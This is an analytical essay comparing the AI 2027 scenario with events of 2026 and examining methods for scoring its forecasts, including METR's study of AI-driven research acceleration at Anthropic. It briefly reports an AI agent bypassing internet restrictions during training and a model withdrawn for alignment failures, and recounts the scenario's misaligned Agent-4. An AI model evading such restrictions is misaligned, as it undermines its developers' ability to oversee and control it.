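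AI 2027 was right that China would smuggle advanced chips. It estimates in a footnote that smuggling brings in about 60,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips between mid-2025 and mid-2026, which provide 30% of the computing power China adds that year. In late November 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that GB200 and GB300 chips had reached at least two Chinese data centres, although the United States had not approved them for export to China. This confirms the type of chip but not the quantity. Nvidia had also stopped shipping AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after the United States tightened its rules. AI 2027 has the White House strengthening export restrictions in August 2027, nine months after *The Wire*'s report.

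Chinese developers may also have found an easier way to catch up than stealing weights. Mowshowitz argues that the leading open models, most of which are Chinese, depend largely on unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on a rival model's answers. In the scenario, China uses spies and smugglers but not distillation. A distilled model usually falls short of the original, so distillation would not bring China close to parity the way stealing Agent-2 does in the scenario.

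### The lead between companies

AI 2027 has OpenBrain leading by three to nine months at the end of 2025. When its authors graded the scenario, they put the real lead at zero to two months. A reader of the grading objected that no company was in the lead, because each was ahead in different areas, and pointed out that the authors had not said which company was leading.

Hacking was probably an exception in 2026. In April, Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team for testing dangerous abilities, estimated that competitors would need six to 18 months to match Mythos. On 1 September, about five months after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named GPT-6 Astra the company's first model at its "Critical" level for hacking. The companies use different scales, so five months is only a rough measure of the gap, but it falls within AI 2027's range. Across all abilities, the race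 still looked close at the end of the year. In early December, Mowshowitz was mostly using Claude Opus 5.5 rather than OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which he thought was more intelligent but less useful in many ways.

A company with a nine-month lead can withhold its best model and still sell the best product on the market, but a company with a one-month lead would soon lose customers if it did the same. Because the real lead is small, any one company would find it harder to sustain the long period of secret progress that AI 2027 describes, unless its rivals withheld their models too.

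### Protest and public opinion

The 10,000-person protest that AI 2027 predicts for late 2026 can't yet count as a miss, because the period runs to the end of December. The scenario makes stronger claims about public opinion for 2027. In July, 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove, and by October 20% name AI as the country's most important problem. *AI 2027 vs. Reality* judged in February 2026 that public alarm was nowhere near the October level. The survey the authors used supported this judgment, though they later came to doubt the survey.

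Politicians became alarmed much sooner than AI 2027 predicts. In the scenario, Congress turns against the AI companies in October 2027, after a newspaper publishes leaked evidence about Agent-4. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes how an April 2026 congressional roundtable on the uses of AI turned to fears of destruction. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) reports that in September, Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing on AI risks for senators of both parties.

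That same month, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing an AI safety bill. A researcher who had resigned from Anthropic had alarmed some lawmakers by warning that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

### Pauses, the accord and talks with China

AI 2027 has no pause in 2026. In September 2027, OpenBrain's safety team asks the company to stop using Agent-4, but managers hesitate because the leading Chinese company is only two months behind.

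In reality, the companies began pausing some work in the summer of 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra before release because of alignment failures, but released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day.

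These pauses are evidence against the scenario's premise that a close race makes stopping almost impossible. The American companies had smaller leads over one another than OpenBrain has over its rivals, and they paused anyway. But the pauses were partial, and the first ones lasted only weeks. GPT-6.2 Astra was available by early December, about two months after OpenAI withdrew its predecessor. Competition may have made the companies unwilling to wait longer.

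AI 2027 also describes the trailing companies asking for regulation in July 2027 because they can no longer compete with OpenBrain. In reality, the leading companies asked for it in 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). By early December OpenAI had announced at least a limited version of this, and Amodei had published a second essay listing five things that AI legislation should include.

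On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House accord, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes it as voluntary. Mowshowitz noted that it also allowed the companies to meet and agree on safety standards. The nearest event in AI 2027 is the oversight committee of October 2027, a year later, in which government employees help to manage OpenBrain, a role the accord does not give them. *AI 2027 vs. Reality* had called government oversight "earlier but weaker" because of a California law, in force since January, that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The accord, too, is earlier but weaker than the oversight in AI 2027.

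The talks with China differ more from the scenario. In AI 2027, Chinese diplomats propose arms control in August 2027 without success, and in November the President rejects a treaty because America is winning. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. IFP (2026), an American policy research group, recommended using the dialogue to draft joint guidelines for managing rapid AI progress and to prepare ways of verifying them. A dialogue is far short of a treaty, but it is more than China's diplomats achieve in the scenario.

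AI 2027 may have contributed to some of this caution. *AI 2027 vs. Reality* reports that the website had received nearly a million visits and that Vice President JD Vance had reportedly read the scenario. In August 2026, five weeks before Amodei's essay, the AI Futures Project published proposals for regulation in *How to pace the US frontier*, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. Nobody can measure how much difference this made. If reading the scenario made some officials or executives more careful, that would explain part of its error about 2026.

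## Counting and averaging the results

A grader can reduce AI 2027's results to one number by counting how many of its claims came true or by averaging their pace scores. In 2026, graders using these methods published figures ranging from 51% to 90%. They mostly agreed about what had happened. Their figures differ because they included different claims, treated unclear results differently and used different kinds of average.

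### What share of the claims came true

In April 2026, an independent tracker covered 53 of AI 2027's predictions. It listed 14 as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule, ten as on track and four as behind. Another 13 were "emerging", apparently meaning some early evidence but not enough for a verdict, and nine were not yet testable. AI agents gathered the evidence, and the tracker's author approved each change of status.

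The author treated the confirmed, ahead and on-track predictions as successes, which makes 27. The percentage then depends on what the grader divides by.

| Counted as successes | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14 confirmed | 44 testable predictions | 32% |
| 27 confirmed, ahead or on track | All 53 predictions | 51% |
| 27 confirmed, ahead or on track | 44 testable predictions | 61% |
| 27 confirmed, ahead or on track | 31 predictions with a firm status | 87% |
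| 40, adding the emerging predictions | 44 testable predictions | 91% |

The published figure of 51% is too harsh because it counts predictions that nobody could test yet as failures. Dividing by the 44 testable predictions avoids this.

The 87% is too generous because it leaves out the emerging predictions, which are unlikely to be representative of the rest. The tracker requires explicit evidence before a prediction can leave that group. An event such as the signing of a defence contract is usually announced, but there may never be a clear moment that proves an event didn't happen. A prediction like the one about China's national AI effort could therefore stay "emerging" for months after its date had passed, while successes moved quickly into the confirmed group.

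The share of testable predictions that succeed is 61% if all 13 emerging predictions fail and 91% if they all come true. Both figures assume that the ten on-track predictions will come true, but "on track" is the grader's own forecast. Those ten had not happened yet, and they make up more than a third of the 27 predictions counted as successes.

Other scorecards have the same problem. In mid-2026, a grader assessed eight major predictions from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible. Three were on track, one was wrong, two were open and two were too early to grade. The success rate is 38% if the grader counts all eight, 50% if they count the six that were not too early, and 75% if they count only the four with a verdict. The grader also published in advance what evidence would change each verdict,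 a useful practice that others could copy.

The share of predictions that came true and the pace of progress are different quantities, though the AI 2027 tracker's author thought the 51% was broadly in line with the scenario authors' estimate that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. Suppose every prediction in a scenario was due after ten months and came true after eleven. Progress would be at about 91% of the predicted pace, but the share that had come true by the deadline would be 0%. If half the predictions came true exactly on time and the other half never did, the share would be 50%, and no single pace would describe the result.

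### Late results and half credit

Anyone counting hits and misses needs a rule for late results. Of AI 2027's two benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, the OSWorld forecast came true up to four months late, and the SWE-bench Verified forecast was still unmet at the end of the year. A grader who accepts results up to four months late would count one success out of two instead of none.

The further ahead a forecast looks, the more lateness it is reasonable to allow. A month hardly matters in a forecast for 2035, but it is a large error in a forecast made four months ahead. *Checking in on AI-2027* accepted a SWE-bench score that was a month late and three points short. A commenter replied that the target date, August, was only about four months away when the scenario came out. If models reached the predicted score in October or November, they would have taken 40–50% longer than forecast.

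The tracker's author later described the OSWorld forecast as basically confirmed, just late. The author still considered the SWE-bench forecast behind because, although models may since have reached 85%, they would have done so 10 to 12 months after the target date. Both judgments are sensible, but they imply that a forecast goes from "confirmed" to "behind" somewhere between four and ten months late. A grader should choose the cutoff before looking at the results.

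Some graders give half credit for near misses. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions each year and grades them in the next edition as hits, partial hits or misses. A partial hit gets the direction right but fails a specific condition, for example because the event was smaller than predicted or involved a different company. Of the 69 forecasts graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. The success rate is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if partial hits get half credit.

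Whether partial hits get half credit matters more within a single year. The ten forecasts from 2024 produced five hits, two partial hits and three misses. The ten from 2025 produced two hits, five partial hits and again three misses. If only full hits count, the success rate fell from 50% to 20%. With half credit for partial hits, it fell only from 60% to 45%.

Half credit counts a near miss for more than a complete failure, but it also lets a lenient grader record a miss as a partial hit. The State of AI Report, which grades its own predictions, tells readers to be suspicious of its partial hits for that reason. A grader also shouldn't give half credit just because a result is uncertain. Giving half credit to the tracker's 13 emerging predictions would produce a score of 76% on the testable predictions, but those 13 are unresolved, so the score would rest on a forecast that half of them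 will come true.

### Easy predictions

A count gives easy and difficult predictions the same credit. AI 2027's description of companies training models on a written list of principles was already true when the scenario came out, so it adds one success to the total without showing any foresight. The State of AI Report notes that a forecaster who always predicted that nothing unusual would happen "would score well and say nothing".

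Weather forecasters deal with this with skill scores, which compare a forecaster with a simple method. To calculate the score, the grader counts how many predictions the simple method would have got right, then divides the forecaster's additional successes by the largest number of additional successes possible.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a forecaster who extended existing trends in April 2025 would have got 20 of the tracker's 44 testable predictions right. AI 2027 got 27 right, which is seven more out of a possible 24, so its skill score is 29%. If the trend forecaster would have got 25 right, AI 2027's skill score would be 11%, or two more out of a possible 19. Its plain success rate is 61% in both cases.

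Choosing an alternative forecast to compare with AI 2027 is difficult. Epoch AI's survey of forecasts for 2025 is one option for benchmark scores, but respondents who expected machines to match humans at every task before 2030 tended to forecast higher scores than those who expected this later. How bold a prediction looks can therefore depend on which group's forecasts it is compared with.

Probabilities would also make the grading fairer. If AI 2027 had given one for each claim, a grader could have used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. A failed claim given a 10% chance would score 0.01 and one given a 90% chance would score 0.81, whereas a count would record each as one miss.

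### Predictions that repeat one another

Several of AI 2027's predictions depend on the same events. If companies had bought far fewer chips in 2025, then capital spending, the number of chips in use, data centre power use and the size of training runs would probably all have been below forecast. A grader would then have counted one mistake as four misses. In reality most of the compute forecasts did well, so counting them separately raised AI 2027's score.

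Statisticians can estimate how much information overlapping results contain. If *n* results vary by similar amounts and every pair has the same correlation *r*, their average is as informative as this many independent results:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

A grader who treats seven closely related predictions as seven separate tests will be too confident in the result. Seven uncorrelated results count as seven, but with a correlation of 0.5 they count as only 1.75 independent results, and with 0.8 as about 1.2. Nobody has measured the correlation between AI 2027's compute predictions, but they are not perfect duplicates, since the largest training run probably stopped growing in 2025 while the number of chips kept rising.

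A list of predictions can also be unrepresentative because some are much easier to grade than others. Predictions with numbers and dates, such as those about benchmark scores and revenue, nearly always get a verdict. Claims about how governments and companies will behave are often marked unclear or too early to test, and so are left out of the percentage. AI 2027's success rate therefore describes its more measurable claims, which tend to extend existing trends.

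### Categories or single predictions

Pace scores show how late a result is, so the grader doesn't have to call it a success or a failure. But an average of pace scores can give overlapping predictions too much weight. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project scored 15 numerical predictions, seven of which were about compute. The mean score was 75% and the median was 84%. The mean is lower because a few very low scores pull it down.

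The project preferred to group the predictions into categories, take the mean or median of each, and then combine the categories. This gave results between 58% and 66%. The headline figure of roughly 65% is near the top of that range.

Seven of the 15 predictions concern compute, so compute gets 47% of the weight when every prediction counts equally. The project judged compute to be mostly on pace, so this example assumes those seven predictions averaged exactly 1. The other eight must then have averaged 0.53 to produce an overall mean of 0.75. If compute were instead one of five equal categories, its weight would fall to 20%, and the overall average would be about 0.62 with the other categories still at 0.53. These are not the project's own category scores, but they show that the weight on compute could explain the whole difference between the two methods.

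The project explained that compute was less central than other areas to tracking AI progress. Most of its uncertainty about timelines concerns how capable models will be for a given amount of compute, and graders can measure capabilities directly. This is a good reason, because a forecast of chip purchases is much less useful once people can test new models.

However, the project published this explanation together with the results, and graders who already know the scores can usually find a sensible argument for whichever weights give the answer they prefer. In this case the choice lowered the authors' own grade, but a slower pace also fit the longer timelines they had adopted during 2025, which gave them a possible motive other than flattering themselves. Nothing suggests that this affected their decision, though publishing the weights in April 2025 would have removed the doubt.

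In its February grading, the project named research uplift, revenues and valuations, the coding time horizon and other benchmarks as the measures it would follow most closely in 2026. Compute was not on the list. The project did not say how much weight each measure would get, so it could still choose the weights after the results are known.

Weighting categories equally also means choosing which predictions matter more. If research uplift is its own category, a single educated guess counts as much as all seven compute predictions together. That may suit someone who thinks uplift is the most important quantity in AI 2027, but not someone who distrusts the estimate.

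### How far should high scores make up for low ones?

In an ordinary average, a high score on one measure makes up for a low score on another. Statisticians call this compensation, and it is a familiar problem in building composite indicators, which combine several statistics into one.

In an example from the OECD's 2008 handbook on composite indicators, one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four measures, and another scores 6 on all of them. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, although the first country does badly on three measures. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes the fourth root, is about 2.1 for the first country and 6 for the second.

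In 2010, the United Nations switched its Human Development Index, which combines measures of health, education and income, from an arithmetic mean to a geometric mean. A country with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 gets 0.70 under the arithmetic mean but 0.62 under the geometric mean, so one very poor result lowers the total more. The economist Martin Ravallion objected that, because the new formula multiplies the scores, the value it placed on an extra year of life depended heavily on a country's income and was very low in the poorest countries. A formula that limits how far high scores can offset low ones still implies an exchange rate between the measures, and that rate may be hard to defend.

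The same choice makes a large difference to AI 2027's grade. The illustration below uses five scores: research uplift (0.17), SWE-bench Verified (0.19), company finances (0.80), compute (1.00) and the time horizon (1.04). The scores for uplift, finances and the time horizon come from the scenario's authors. The SWE-bench score is the share of the predicted gain that models achieved by the deadline, and the compute score stands for "mostly on pace". The illustration does not reconstruct the authors' calculation, and its arithmetic mean is so close to their headline figure partly by coincidence.

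| Method | Result | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.64 | Fast progress in one area can make up for slow progress in another |
| Median | 0.80 | A few of the scores may be badly wrong |
| Geometric mean | 0.49 | All areas matter, and weak ones should cost more |
| Harmonic mean | 0.35 | The question is how long the areas will take, on average, to reach a given point |
| Minimum | 0.17 | Nothing can happen until the slowest area catches up |

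The arithmetic mean of the pace scores measures average progress so far. After ten months, the five measures had advanced an average of 6.4 months along the scenario's path. At these speeds, they would need more than ten months on average to cover another 6.4 months of the scenario, because the slow measures take much longer than the fast ones. They would need an average of 2.9 years to cover one year of the scenario, which corresponds to a pace of 0.35, the harmonic mean.

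Whether the arithmetic mean is suitable for predicting the takeoff depends on whether one kind of progress can replace another. A company with more computing power than expected can run more experiments, which partly makes up for weaker help from AI. But a high company valuation can't make up for AI that is worse at research, except by helping the company raise money for more chips.

The geometric mean treats scores as ratios, which suits a measure of speed. If one area moves twice as fast as predicted and another half as fast, their geometric mean is exactly 1, while their arithmetic mean is 1.25. But the geometric mean becomes unreliable when a score is close to zero, and a single score of zero makes it zero. AI 2027 has at least two measures with scores at or near zero, the largest training run and public attention to AI. Scoring either as zero would make the whole grade zero, however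 doubtful the evidence for that score.

The median avoids that problem because it ignores how low the lowest scores are. In the illustration, the median would still be 0.80 even if uplift and SWE-bench had made no progress. This helps if those scores come from poor measurements, but not if they are accurate and show that something important is missing.

The minimum score is the right choice only when every area is necessary and none can substitute for another. It also depends entirely on one area's score, here the disputed one for uplift.

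### How much reasonable changes move the result

People who build composite indicators usually test their results by changing one decision at a time. The next table applies this test to the five scores, using changes that a grader could reasonably defend.

| Change | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Compare the time horizon with the faulty graph that readers originally saw (0.66) | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
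| Leave out SWE-bench Verified | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Treat company valuations as back on schedule, as Lifland did in spring 2026 (finances at 1.08) | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Score uplift by its growth alone (1.00) | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

The arithmetic mean ranges from 0.56 to 0.81, and the median from 0.66 to 1. The median is normally more stable, but with only five scores it can jump when one changes. Treating valuations as back on schedule raises the median from 0.80 to 1, because the middle score is then the one for compute instead of finances.

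Three of these changes concern how to measure a result or which results to include. Only the change to valuations reflects something that happened after the February grading. So two graders could report 0.56 and 0.81 and still agree about how AI is progressing.

The AI Futures Project's published averages also vary enough to change its forecast. The takeoff would begin in April 2028 at a constant pace of 58% and in May 2027 at 84%, a difference of 11 months from the same 15 predictions. Using the minimum of 0.17 from the illustration would delay the takeoff until mid-2035.

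### From 65% to 70–90%

The headline figure rose during 2026, but the AI Futures Project also changed what went into it.

| Date | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | About 65% | 15 predictions for 2025, combined by category |
| February 2026 | 75% (mean) or 84% (median) | The same 15 predictions, combined individually |
| July 2026 | Nearer 75% | A note added to the February grading |
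| August 2026 | 70–90%, with 75% as the working figure | A revised list of predictions, with several choices of measures and averages |

For the August assessment, the AI Futures Project removed old predictions, including the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025 and the compute forecasts for late 2025. It also left out the forecast of computing power at China's leading company because there was too little data. Removing forecasts whose dates have long passed is reasonable for estimating the current speed. But SWE-bench Verified had one of the lowest scores in February, so removing it would tend to raise the average even if nothing else changed. In the five-score illustration, removing it raises the mean from 0.64 to 0.75. Removing compute forecasts that were mostly on pace could have lowered the average.

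At least part of the increase was probably real, because since the grading, revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario and valuations had largely caught up. The published averages don't show how much of it was real. Government statisticians have the same problem when they change the basket of goods in a price index, and they usually solve it by calculating one period with both baskets. The AI Futures Project could do the same by applying the August list to the February data. The difference between that result and the August figure would then come from progress rather than the change of list.

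The choice of headline also makes the rise look smaller than it does when measured by the midpoints of the ranges. The February headline of 65% was near the top of its range, and the August working figure of 75% is near the bottom of its own. That is a rise of ten points, while the midpoints rose 18 points, from 62% to 80%. However, averaging the predictions individually in February would already have given 75% or 84%, both of which are within the August range.

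Press reports tend to omit these details. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) put progress toward AGI at about two-thirds of the pace the authors expected. The 65% was an average of numerical predictions that included company valuations and compute, and the authors never presented it as a direct measure of progress toward AGI. They had also expected events to run somewhat slower than the scenario, so two-thirds of the scenario's pace is more than two-thirds of the pace they expected.

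Observer added that the authors had moved the likely arrival of AGI to between 2029 and 2032. Those dates are later than the ones the February grading derived from the 65%, and they probably come from the authors' personal forecasts, which were also based on other evidence. In February, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. A reader of the article could easily think the authors had calculated the delay from the 65%.

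### Reporting a profile of scores

A grader can publish a separate score for each area instead of combining the results. For February 2026, these scores would show research uplift and OpenAI's valuation far behind schedule, and revenue and the time horizon (on the corrected trajectory) slightly ahead. None of them is close to the 65% headline figure. Someone who heard only that figure might think everything was running about a third slower than predicted, when some measures were on time and others had barely moved.

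A profile is especially useful when a forecaster is much better at some subjects than others. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, and finds that its technical forecasts held up while most of its political, geopolitical and cultural ones did not. A single success rate for the whole scenario would hide that difference. The difference matters because, in Nardo's view, politics and the economy will increasingly determine how AI develops, so a good record on technology is becoming a weaker reason to trust a forecaster.

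The State of AI Report's record is uneven too. In July 2026, its forecasts about the AI industry, such as adoption and new products, scored 75% with half credit. Research forecasts scored 63%, hardware forecasts 44%, and forecasts about geopolitics and investment 38% each. Many of the failures were predictions of specific deals that never closed. Geopolitics and investment had only four forecasts each, so changing one verdict from a miss to a hit would raise that area's score by 25 points. Because each area has fewer forecasts, its score is less reliable than the total.

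AI 2027's results so far do not closely fit the pattern Nardo describes. Its forecasts of revenue and capital spending have done better than most of its numerical forecasts about capabilities. Its political forecasts have a mixed record, since some events happened more than a year earlier than forecast and others have not happened. AI 2027 therefore may not share the strengths and weaknesses of Kokotajlo's earlier scenario.

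Profiles, however, make selective quotation easy. A supporter can cite revenue while a critic cites uplift, and both will be correct. A single number with a published method is harder to misuse this way, provided the grader chose the method before seeing the results. The best compromise is probably to publish the profile first, then the total and the range of totals that other reasonable methods would give.

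A forecaster also cannot get a date for the takeoff from a profile alone. They first have to decide which of the scores the takeoff depends on, and how much it depends on each.

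## Which dimensions the later chapters depend on

The takeoff in AI 2027 depends mainly on research uplift. Computing power and coding ability matter because they raise uplift, while theft, rivalry and government decisions mostly determine how the takeoff ends. Other forecasts, such as the rise in the stock market, could be badly wrong without changing anything in the 2027 chapters.

### The causal chain

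In AI 2027, growing computing power and better training produce coding agents that help OpenBrain's researchers. The agents speed up research, which leads to better agents, and this loop produces the superhuman coder and then the superhuman AI researcher. In Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten, AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The theft of Agent-2 keeps China close behind and gives American officials a reason not to stop AI development.

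Most of OpenBrain's progress in 2027 comes from the loop. With uplift at 3 from January, 4 from March, 10 from June and 50 from September, OpenBrain makes more than 20 years of ordinary algorithmic progress that year. If uplift stayed at 1.9, its level at the end of 2026, the company would make slightly less than two years of progress. It might still build a superhuman coder, but superintelligence would be years further away.

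Computing power matters most before the loop starts, while its growth still provides about half of AI progress. If it grew at half the expected rate then, overall progress would slow by a quarter. Once uplift reached 10, the same shortfall would slow progress by less than 5%, because algorithms would account for nearly all progress by then.

That calculation treats computing power only as a way to train larger models. Researchers also need it for experiments, and AI assistants are less useful to a company that has too few chips to test their ideas. A chip shortage would therefore probably lower uplift as well, though nobody knows by how much. The authors respond that smarter researchers waste fewer experiments.

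| Dimension | What a large miss would do to the later chapters |
|---|---|
| Computing power | Delay them |
| Coding ability | Delay them, or stop them if agents reached a lasting limit |
| Research uplift | Delay them if it grew slowly, or stop them if it stayed close to 1 |
| Research taste | Lengthen the gap between the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher |
| Revenue and valuations | Delay them if companies could no longer pay for chips |
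| Adoption outside AI companies | Change little, except through revenue |
| Theft and the distance between rivals | Change the ending |
| Government decisions | Change the ending, or stop the story through an enforced pause |
| Stock market and size of protests | Change almost nothing |

The theft of Agent-2 shows that a political event can matter a great deal without affecting the speed of research. In the race ending, the committee's vote on whether to keep using Agent-4 would have been tied if one member had changed sides. If China had not stolen Agent-2, it would have been further behind, and the members who wanted to stop would have had a stronger argument. A grader who learns that no theft took place should therefore change their view of the ending more than their date for the takeoff.

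A pause is different because a long one would delay the takeoff past the AI Futures Project's dates even if every estimate behind them were correct. Those dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. The pauses of 2026 were short and partial.

### Why uplift might deserve the most weight

Newman considered uplift the most important part of AI 2027's forecast. The forecast's causal chain supports this view, because a long time horizon or a large data centre contributes to the takeoff only if it helps researchers make progress faster. If graders could measure uplift precisely, they would learn little more about the current speed of research from the other scores.

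Lifland objects that nobody can observe uplift directly. That is a good reason to give uplift less weight, because an error in the most heavily weighted measure distorts the total most. Even so, the AI 2027 team has since moved some way towards Newman's position. By August 2026, the team preferred coding uplift (how many times faster AI makes the work of software engineers at AI companies) to METR's time horizon, which Kokotajlo had favoured earlier in the year. They found it hard to decide what time horizon would show that AI had fully automated coding, or even whether any finite horizon would. They had a clearer idea of how much coding uplift would show it, which Kokotajlo estimated at 20 times. They still thought time horizons were easier to measure.

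### Trials with programmers

The most rigorous evidence on coding speed comes from a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%.

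Random assignment matters because developers would otherwise use AI mainly on the tasks it suits, and a comparison would then partly measure the difference between tasks. But the trial was a poor guide to uplift at a leading AI company. The developers already knew their projects thoroughly, so they had less to gain from an assistant, and the models are now well out of date.

METR's follow-up trial, which began in late 2025, estimated that newly recruited developers worked at 1.04 times normal speed with AI, and developers returning from the first trial at 1.2 times. METR (2026) thought these figures were too low, because some developers had stopped submitting tasks they did not want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

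Leaving out a single task can hide a large speedup. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, so AI makes the developer 1.9 times as fast. If the developer leaves out the long task, the other nine take 18 hours either way and the trial finds no effect. Randomisation can't correct this because it happens after the developer has chosen the tasks. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described the original slowdown and explained why its method had become unreliable.

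Speed on a fixed list of tasks also doesn't measure the value of a person's work, because programmers with AI take on projects they would otherwise have skipped, often less important ones. In a larger survey in the spring, METR (2026) therefore asked people how much more value they produced because of AI tools, and how much money they would want to give the tools up.

### What Anthropic's staff report

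Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In the company's surveys, their estimate of coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in the seven months to April 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls in October, users of the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

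METR considered the October polls very weak evidence because staff answered them with little effort. It had also criticised the small sample, coarse questions and framing of an earlier survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately (METR, 2026). In the 2025 trial, for example, the developers thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

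Even an accurate answer of 12 would not mean that Anthropic was making progress 12 times as fast. If AI does half of a researcher's work 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the researcher finishes everything about 1.8 times faster. Waiting for experiments and chips reduces the gain further. The trend in the answers is more useful than their level, because if staff exaggerate by about the same amount each time, their answers still show that AI's help was growing very quickly.

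### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR tried to measure Anthropic's progress directly. Four METR researchers worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October. They examined test scores for unreleased models, training data, computing power and staffing, and conducted about 15 interviews. They published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

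METR used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that the index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards. METR estimated the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

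METR then had to work out how much of the increase came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted so long, Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

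The 80% is the weakest part of the estimate. Progress can speed up because of a new technique, without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Those models appeared before October 2025, so they don't directly explain the later change at Anthropic, but another technique might.

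Outsiders can't check METR's answer to this objection because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes would show other developers how to go faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics already doubted how well METR could act as a check on Anthropic when it needed the company's cooperation.

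The index may overstate the gain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two reasons METR gave for this, that the tests cover tasks that are easy to verify and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. With other assumptions about how hard the tests are, METR obtained ratios from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

Much also depends on unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three between July and October, and they scored higher than anything it had released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz wrote that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. Including the internal models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9.

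Anthropic's earlier statements had been more cautious. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models improve, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Anthropic reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In its August risk report, the company did not believe it had reached the threshold. In September, it estimated in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's tests and risks, that progress had accelerated by a factor of at least 1.5.

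METR thought the public version of the August report understated how much progress was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met the threshold, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the redacted evidence.

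METR's results don't settle that question. The confidence interval includes values well below 2. Anthropic's threshold also uses the fastest sustained rate as its baseline, so doubling the rate from before October 2025 might not be enough if that rate was unusually slow. The evidence makes it likely that Anthropic's progress accelerated and that AI contributed, but it is much less certain that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast.

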